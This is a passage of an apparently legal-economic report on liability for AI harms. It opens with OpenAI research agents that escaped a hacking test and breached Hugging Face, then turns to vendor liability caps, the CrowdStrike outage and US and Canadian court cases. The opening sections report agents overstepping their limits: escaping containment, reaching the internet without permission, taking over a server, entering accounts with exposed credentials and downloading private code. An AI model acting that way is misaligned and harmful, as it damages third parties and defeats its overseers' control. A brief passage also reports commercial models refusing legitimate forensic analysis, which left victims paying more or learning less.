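OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the breach of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it in the week of the 13th and announced it on the 16th. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the breach to an autonomous AI agent but says the company did not know which model it used. It could have been a commercial model that someone had prompted to ignore its safety rules, or a model that anyone can download.

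On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, a detail that Willison (2026) picks out as a favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the breach ended.

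The companies identified the source by comparing evidence, a step that Reid and colleagues found difficult when each organisation has only its own logs. Until then, Hugging Face could not have made a claim against anyone, or even asked for the relevant records to be kept, because it did not know where the breach had come from.

A week's delay probably did little harm to any claim. The greater danger is that some victims never learn who harmed them, which weakens the incentive to take care in Shavell's model of accidents. If victims identify the injurer in only a fraction q of cases, its expected payment falls from the expected harm, p(x)h, to q·p(x)h. With q at one quarter, the injurer pays on average $5 million for a $20 million harm, so some worthwhile precautions would cost it more than they save it. OpenAI had good enough records to recognise its own agents, and it admitted responsibility.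 A lab with worse records might never have known, and a lab that expects to owe a lot has less reason to investigate.

### The firms in between

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog software product that OpenAI was running on its own servers. JFrog fixed the flaw, and the two companies presented the work as a collaboration. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for JFrog's new release. There is no public sign that either company has asked the other for money. If OpenAI ever compensated Hugging Face, it could in theory try to recover the money from JFrog, but it would have to explain why it had relied on one supplier's product to contain a hacking test.

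The agents took over an application that required no login and used it as a staging post. The application belonged to a customer of Modal, the cloud company that hosted it. OpenAI's report quotes Modal as saying that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". That may well be true, but it does little to help the customer.

Another of the services is identified only as Organization 1. The agents stored files in one user's account there, and OpenAI found no evidence of damage beyond that account. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used credentials already exposed online to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. It promised to notify the services' owners. The account holders would struggle to show much financial loss, so they are unlikely to claim compensation.

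### What the breach cost

Hugging Face has not published what it spent on the response. It closed the flaws in its own data processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, a small task that adds up to a lot of work across all of them.

Safety measures at other AI companies made the investigation harder. Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days. A victim without the hardware or expertise to do this would have spent more on the investigation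 or learned less about the attack.

The damage could have been much worse. The agents accessed five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to the kind of test they were taking, according to a passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

OpenAI also suffered losses. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers, tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and on 25 July stopped all work with the research model that had driven most of the attack. On 7 August Fortune put the reputational damage in the millions (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). These losses give OpenAI a reason, perhaps a strong one, to be more careful, but none of the money went to Hugging Face.

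### The $100 million request

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and then posted two requests on X on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records, so that any researcher could study what they did, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

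The computing power was meant to help developers who use Hugging Face's platform build cyber defences, not to cover the company's losses, although the press called the request a bill. The amount does not seem to be based on any estimate of damage. If OpenAI paid, companies protected by those defences would benefit, but Hugging Face would still have to cover its own clean-up.

OpenAI has partly disclosed the records. It gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, mostly from 7–13 July. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That is more than most companies disclose after a breach, though outsiders still depend on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI also helped with Hugging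 Face's investigation and admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work.

When CNN asked about the computing power in early August, Delangue would say only that there were "good talks". As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had committed any of it or paid Hugging Face anything.

In the same interview, Delangue said Hugging Face would not sue because it has about 200 staff and neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with one of the largest AI developers. He said the field needs cooperation more than conflict, but insisted that existing law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026)). OpenAI was also a customer, which gave Hugging Face a commercial reason to stay on good terms. If Hugging Face's provable losses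 were mainly staff time and consultants' fees, a lawsuit might have cost more than the company recovered.

The shortage of resources may not last. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Delangue said Hugging Face had approached Nvidia during the summer because it needed more resources and scale (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*). The price makes it hard to argue that the breach ruined the company. Nvidia could easily afford to sue, but it is also one of OpenAI's backers (NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The sale should close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has been asking how it would affect competition.

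### Others go to court

Hugging Face was unwilling to sue, but a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*). LASST probably took this indirect route because only the owners of the affected computers and data can sue under the anti-hacking law itself.

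LASST still has to show that OpenAI harmed it. It argues that it had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the hack. OpenAI could answer that responding to dangerous AI research is what LASST exists to do. An OpenAI spokesperson has called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The group does not ask for damages. It wants an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices, and in particular against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. The word "knowingly" could cause trouble, because OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach ended. LASST's answer is that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, since they switched off the models' safeguards and set them tasks that they could not solve as intended. (Another California law, AB 316, stops a defendant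 from arguing that its AI acted on its own.)

LASST also calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice, and refers to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In LASST's view, OpenAI creates the danger and then tells everyone else to pay for protection. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. An injunction would work more like regulation than compensation, because OpenAI would have to take precautions but Hugging Face would recover nothing.

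State governments had acted earlier. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of test until it could show that the tests were under control. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in the state's investigation of whether OpenAI violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Consumer law is an awkward fit because the model that led the attack was a research model OpenAI never meant to sell, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Any fine would normally go to the state.

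Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Prosecutors would probably have trouble proving intent. Morris released his worm deliberately, though it spread further than he planned, whereas OpenAI meant to contain its agents.

### A new kind of risk, or one company's mistake

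OpenAI and Delangue both called the incident unprecedented. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. Delangue pointed out that Anthropic also found problems when it checked its own tests. Some security researchers are less impressed and blame human error, specifically OpenAI's failure to isolate a test environment (Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

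If the breach reflects a new danger that every company will soon face, the case for paying for defences jointly is good, and OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If OpenAI was simply careless, other companies have no reason to contribute, and Hugging Face has a fairly ordinary negligence claim for the cost of its clean-up. Delangue treats the breach as the whole industry's problem but asks one company to pay.

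OpenAI's chronology partly supports both views. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, so "misconfiguration" is too simple. But OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to unexpected activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of its Artifactory server. The company took the server offline, made fixes over two days, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the escape began. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

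Under a negligence rule, a court would have to decide whether a careful lab would have restarted so soon. Strict liability would avoid that question, because OpenAI would pay whether or not anyone could have predicted the attack. It would also give labs a reason to look for dangers that no one has seen. Strict liability seems the better rule for hacking tests, since only the lab knows that a test is running and only the lab can stop it.

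The objection is that victims also need a reason to take care. Hugging Face had flaws to fix. In September Delangue blamed the breach on engineering mistakes, though the Hindustan Times' summary doesn't make clear whether he meant Hugging Face's or OpenAI's. Courts can reduce a victim's damages to reflect its share of the fault. Even with full compensation from OpenAI, Hugging Face would have had good reason to fix its flaws, because criminals could have used them too and would almost certainly never have paid.

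## Vendor contracts, and how the CrowdStrike outage tested them

When a business builds on someone else's AI model, its contract with the vendor usually limits what the vendor owes if something goes wrong. No court seems to have heard a claim over the PocketOS deletion, but the vendors' terms suggest that PocketOS might have recovered little.

### Four vendors' terms

All three of PocketOS's vendors publish terms for business customers: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). SpaceX has since bought Anysphere and renamed its coding agent Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). PocketOS was a small company and may have signed up under different terms. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 provides a comparison with a second model provider. OpenAI replaced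 it in January 2026, but ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, found the same cap in the new version (*OpenAI Business Terms*).

All four vendors cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. They differ in what they promise and in which exceptions they make to the cap.

| Vendor | Warranty of performance | What lifts the cap | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|
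| Anthropic | None | Indemnities | Excluded |
| OpenAI (2025) | Service matches its documentation in all material respects | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Not named, but indirect losses mostly excluded |
| Anysphere | Service substantially matches its documentation | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Excluded, even as a direct loss |
| Railway | None, but credits for downtime | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud | Excluded, including the cost of recovery |

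A vendor's promise that its product will match its documentation gives little protection against failures that come from how products work together. Even if Railway had made this promise, as OpenAI does, the deletion of PocketOS's data would not have broken it, because Railway's interface worked as documented.

Gross negligence is, roughly, an extreme departure from reasonable care, so ordinary carelessness does not lift the cap. Anthropic's terms make no exception for gross negligence, but their limits apply only as far as the law allows, and California law does not let a company excuse its own fraud or wilful injury. Under Anysphere's agreement, the cap does not apply to a customer who proves gross negligence, but the customer still cannot recover for lost data or lost profits, which the agreement excludes separately.

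Several clauses also make the customer bear the particular risks of agents. A customer who lets Anysphere's software run code without review accepts "all risks", including data loss. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. Railway's customers must make their own backups. A customer in PocketOS's position could therefore have lost its claim against Railway over the backups. If it had let Anysphere's software run code without review, it could also have lost its claim against Anysphere over that.

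The cap does not apply to the four vendors' indemnities, which protect customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, for example that a model reproduced a programmer's copyrighted code. None of the indemnities covers a leaked address, a deleted database or a refund sent to the wrong person. All four vendors also exclude some infringement claims that arise from combining their product with someone else's. Still, the indemnities suggest that vendors will accept an uncapped risk when enough buyers ask them to.

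### What the cap does to a claim

If a customer pays a vendor $24,000 a year and loses $2 million when the product fails, a cap of 12 months' fees limits its recovery to $24,000, or 1.2% of the loss. The customer may recover nothing, because a court applies the contract's exclusions before the cap. If the loss consists of lost sales and the cost of rebuilding records, Railway's terms exclude nearly all of it.

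Claiming against several vendors helps only a little. If the customer also paid two other vendors $12,000 each, and could somehow prove that all three had broken their contracts, it could recover at most $48,000, or 2.4% of its loss.

The effect on the vendor's incentives resembles Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If the failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, the customer's expected annual loss is $20,000 and the vendor's expected payment is at most $240. Across 1,000 such customers, the totals are $20 million and $240,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would save far more than it cost overall, but it would cost the vendor more than four times what it saved in damages. The vendor would buy it only if customers paid more for a safer product or threatened to leave.

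Free software usually comes with even less protection. The MIT licence, which covers most of LiteLLM's code, supplies the software "as is" and states that its authors are not liable for any claim or damages, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. A liability cap set as a multiple of fees would be zero, because users pay no fees. These terms are hard to object to when a volunteer gave away some code, but less comfortable when a company gives away a library to attract paying customers, as BerriAI did, and thousands of businesses come to depend on it.

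### How common such terms are

Articles about AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, and that only 17% warrant that their product will match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software vendors. Mack appears to have published these figures first, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Mack compared "a sampling" of AI contracts with contracts for ordinary online software, but did not say how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them.

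Mack also did not say how many of the contracts customers had negotiated. That number could greatly affect the warranty figure, because TermScout reports that most vendors leave this warranty out of their first draft but often add it during negotiations. An earlier TermScout collection held 880 vendors' standard forms and only 289 negotiated agreements (Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022)).

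The sample of 50 AI contracts is also small. Even a random selection of that size would leave a margin of error of about nine points around the 88% figure for liability caps. The figure for ordinary software was 81%, so AI vendors may not cap liability more often than other vendors. The gap in warranties is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, at least in the vendors' standard forms.

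A larger collection comes from Common Paper, which publishes free template contracts. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, some of which are only non-disclosure agreements. Of the cloud software contracts, 99% cap liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96% set that multiple at one. But all these contracts started from Common Paper's template, so the figures partly show what companies didn't bother to change.

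The share of cloud contracts that exempt some claims from any liability cap rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in the year to June 2026. These exemptions mostly cover extreme conduct such as fraud and gross negligence, so they would not help a customer harmed by an ordinary bug. Over the same period, Common Paper began to see vendors add clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output. About a fifth of the contracts now include a negotiated change specific to AI, up from less than 4% in 2024.

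### Why a customer might accept a low cap

Full compensation would be expensive. The customer who pays $24,000 and faces a 1% chance of losing $2 million would pay about $44,000 for a product that included it, before the vendor added anything for lawyers and administration. If a separate daily backup for a few hundred dollars removes most of the risk, the customer is better off buying the cheaper product and the backup.

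Vendors also can't easily tell how much harm a failure would cause each customer. One developer uses a coding agent on a hobby website and another on a hospital's records, and both may pay the same subscription. If the price included full compensation, the hobbyist would be paying for the hospital's risk. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers without a negotiated agreement, state that the company would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on liability. Anysphere has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a product that individuals rent by the month.

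The customer also decides which data an agent can access, what it may do without approval and whether a person checks the result. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, it would be insuring decisions it did not make, and the customer would have less reason to make them carefully. Large buyers such as banks can negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches. They can also require the vendor to carry insurance, as 13% of Common Paper's cloud contracts do.

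This defence works well for a bank. But many deployers click to accept standard terms they had no chance to change, and those terms can be worse. Anysphere's standard terms cap liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and give the user no documentation warranty or indemnity. A developer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The customers least able to negotiate get the least protection, although they are probably also the least able to absorb a loss.

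Even a large buyer faces a chain of separate contracts. Anthropic gives no warranty for other companies' interfaces, OpenAI accepts no responsibility for services it does not supply, and Railway makes no promises about third-party services. Anysphere's disclaimers also cover the suppliers of its AI models and cloud hosting. Each vendor's position is reasonable on its own, since none of them controls the others' products. But the furniture shop from the earlier example could sign all of these contracts without anyone promising that the combination would work. It could pay a consultancy to make that promise, but the consultancy would have the same small claims against the vendors and would either charge for the difference or cap its own liability.

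A cap cannot normally bind a stranger who never agreed to it, but the contracts still affect who pays when a stranger sues. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the cap doesn't limit that duty. If the shop's agent harmed a stranger who then sued OpenAI, the shop could owe OpenAI the entire judgment, but it could recover no more than a year's fees on its own ordinary claims against OpenAI. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules.

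These clauses shift the cost of harm to third parties towards the deployer, which gives it more reason to test the whole system. But if the deployer can't pay, the vendor is left with the bill. So if third parties can win a case against OpenAI, it has some reason to worry about what its smallest customers build.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

The most expensive recent test of a software vendor's liability was an outage that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its attack-detection software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The outage cost the affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. That estimate, from the cloud-outage insurer Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have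 been higher. Parametrix expected insurance to pay for 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between two components. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. In a narrow sense, this was a failure between components. But CrowdStrike had made both and admitted the fault on the day of the crash, so its victims knew at once whom to blame.

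Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. It estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel, Gizmodo reported. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. CrowdStrike argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems, and that Georgia law did not allow Delta to bring such claims as torts (ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*). A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract, so a successful claim for gross negligence could let Delta recover far more than the contract allows.

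On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). She cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Delta can also pursue a claim of computer trespass. Reports disagree about how much else survived. ch-aviation reports that the whole case will go ahead except for two withdrawn claims, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out the most serious claims, including fraud and product liability. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. A Georgia court can dismiss a case at that stage only if it is certain that the plaintiff could not win.

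CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, predicted that the court would either find the case weak or limit damages to a few million dollars (2LT International News). If "a few million" means $5 million, Delta would recover 1% of its $500 million. Although Delta is a much larger customer, that proportion is no better than the 1.2% in the example of the $24,000 customer.

Delta may also have caused some of its own loss. United cancelled only about 1,500 flights, and most other airlines were back to normal within a few days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta for running outdated systems and refusing their help (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). Even if Delta wins, a jury could decide that a more resilient airline would have lost far less. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in return, and both cases were still pending in June 2026, almost two years after the outage,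 according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

### The passengers, and what CrowdStrike changed

The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no contractual cap limited what they could claim. But in June 2025 Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their suit because the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, overrode their state-law claims (Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). On 20 May 2026 the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld a ruling for CrowdStrike without giving reasons, in what appears to be the passengers' appeal (Fifth Circuit, 2026). A month later AJC still described passengers' suits against CrowdStrike as pending, which was probably out of date.

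The Act covers only air travel, so Computer Weekly went too far in concluding that Pitman's ruling effectively shields CrowdStrike from suits by its customers' customers. A hospital patient harmed by the outage would not face the same barrier, though proving that a crashed computer caused the injury could be just as hard.

Passengers had more success against Delta, with which they had a contract. A different judge allowed a class action by passengers who say the airline wrongly refused them full refunds. Delta says it spent millions of dollars on refunds, hotels, food and baggage assistance, and the US Department of Transportation closed its investigation after finding that the airline had paid refunds promptly. Delta thus became the main source of compensation for people stranded by another company's mistake, and it does not yet know how much of that money it can recover.

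In July 2026, United's cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed the airline nothing for the outage because third parties had already compensated United in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The insurer has a financial reason to say this, so the claim needs some caution. But if CrowdStrike was one of those third parties, large customers may be recovering more in private than Delta's long lawsuit suggests.

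The outage hurt CrowdStrike's investors long before any court could act. The company's shares fell 32% in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value (Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026)), more than four times the estimated cost to the Fortune 500. The shares later recovered. Shareholders sued, alleging that executives had misled them about how the company tested its software. Pitman dismissed that case as well, in January 2026, because the shareholders had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, but he let them try to amend their complaint.

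Within weeks of the outage, CrowdStrike announced that it would release this type of update in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and give customers more control over when they received it. It added checks for the kind of mismatch that had caused the crash and hired two outside firms to review its code and quality control. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of having skipped precautions, including a staged release.

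These changes came months before Delta sued, so a court award cannot have forced them, although CrowdStrike may have wanted to look careful to a future jury. The fear of losing customers probably mattered more. Everyone knew that CrowdStrike's update had crashed the computers, and investors could price the damage to its reputation within days. A small, privately held orchestration vendor would face much less of that pressure if its partners disputed its part in a failure.

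## US courts: when a vendor behind the deployer can be sued

The passengers who sued CrowdStrike failed because of a statute specific to air travel. Most strangers who sue an AI vendor would face broader obstacles from tort law, which is mostly state law and so varies by state.

### What a stranger has to prove

A negligence claim begins with duty, a legal obligation to take care towards the victim. California starts from the broad rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* summarises. A vendor can still argue that it could not have foreseen what a customer would build with its product.

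The victim must also show that the vendor's fault contributed to the harm. When the failure comes from how several vendors' parts work together, much of the evidence is in the firms' own logs. The victim can demand those logs in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, but usually must first persuade a judge, without the logs, that the complaint is plausible.

A defective product is easier to sue over because its maker is strictly liable, though for design defects many courts still ask something close to whether the maker was careless. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida compared earlier decisions. A California state judge had found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in California had let users sue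 over particular functions of social media apps as if those functions were products. Judges generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which is a problem for plaintiffs when the harm comes from a language model's output.

The biggest obstacle to suing a vendor after an ordinary software failure is probably the economic loss rule. In most states, people without an injury or property damage cannot recover financial losses in negligence. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak, which had lost customers when thousands of residents moved away for months. Judges worry that one accident can reduce the income of a whole town, with no obvious place to cut off liability. A related version of the rule prevents customers from using tort claims to get around their contracts, and CrowdStrike relied on it against Delta.

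The rule has exceptions, such as one for careless false statements that the victim was meant to rely on. But it would have been an obstacle for the car-rental firms if they had sued Railway or Anysphere over the PocketOS deletion. Their best response might have been to argue that deleted records are property, which courts disagree about. The rule therefore shields vendors from liability for much of the harm that a composition failure is likely to do to strangers.

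The plaintiffs in the two leading American cases against AI vendors did not face this problem. One sued under discrimination statutes, which provide their own remedies, and the other sued over a death.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many large employers use to handle applications. Every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

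The federal statutes Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting.

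Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

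She also excluded vendors whose software takes no part in the decision. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. A hosting company would presumably be excluded for the same reason. It is less clear whether a model provider would be an agent. If Workday rented a general-purpose model to rank applicants, the model would take part in the decision, but the employers would have delegated that decision to Workday, and the provider might not know that anyone was using its model for hiring.

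Lin let Mobley proceed with his claims of disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Under that reasoning, when several firms supply a system, a victim can pursue the vendor without winning against the deployer.

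None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, a step for which Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026).

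According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's argument is largely that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer chose whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, which weakens this point. It would be more useful to compare how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the features. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which could be a serious weakness in their case. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

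### Garcia v. Character Technologies: Google as a component supplier

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app from the start-up Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public on safety grounds. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire the founders.

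Google had not made or distributed the app, so Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. This second rule is close to a rule for composition failures, since it can apply even when the component is sound on its own.

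In May 2025 Conway let the claim go ahead because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough for the start-up to use technology similar to what Google had made public. She also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which Garcia tried to show with Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models. It also requires substantial help, which excludes routine services open to any customer. Conway accepted that Google's services could qualify because Google had allegedly tailored them to the start-up's needs.

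Conway also held that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for complaints about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The defendants argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that so early in the case.

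An ordinary model provider is in a much better position than Google was. In an earlier case that Conway cited, a judge found that a supplier's work with Saturn on designing car seats did not by itself count as substantial participation in integrating them into the cars. A provider that sells access through a standard interface and leaves the rest to customers has probably done less than that. It could still be liable if the model itself was defective. But the rule on integration creates a perverse incentive, because a vendor that helps customers build and test the combined system takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't ask what they are building.

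At this stage of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Google disputed them, saying it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not created or managed any part of the app (Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025)). In January 2026, before any jury had decided the dispute, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed her lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The parties did not disclose the terms, so other vendors cannot tell how much Google paid, if anything.

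### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the deployer alone

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) was far simpler. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, could book a flight and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later refused to grant that fare. Moffatt brought a claim against only the airline in British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

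Air Canada in effect suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity (Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*). The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*). The loss was purely financial, but Moffatt, the customer, had relied on a careless false statement, which is one of the usual exceptions to the rule against recovering such losses.

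Customers are much better off suing the deployer. Moffatt did not need to know who had built Air Canada's chatbot or which component had produced the wrong answer. But if the supplier's contract with Air Canada had the usual liability cap, the supplier may have had little reason to improve the chatbot. This approach also works only when there is a deployer to sue and it can pay.

### AB 316: blaming the machine and blaming each other

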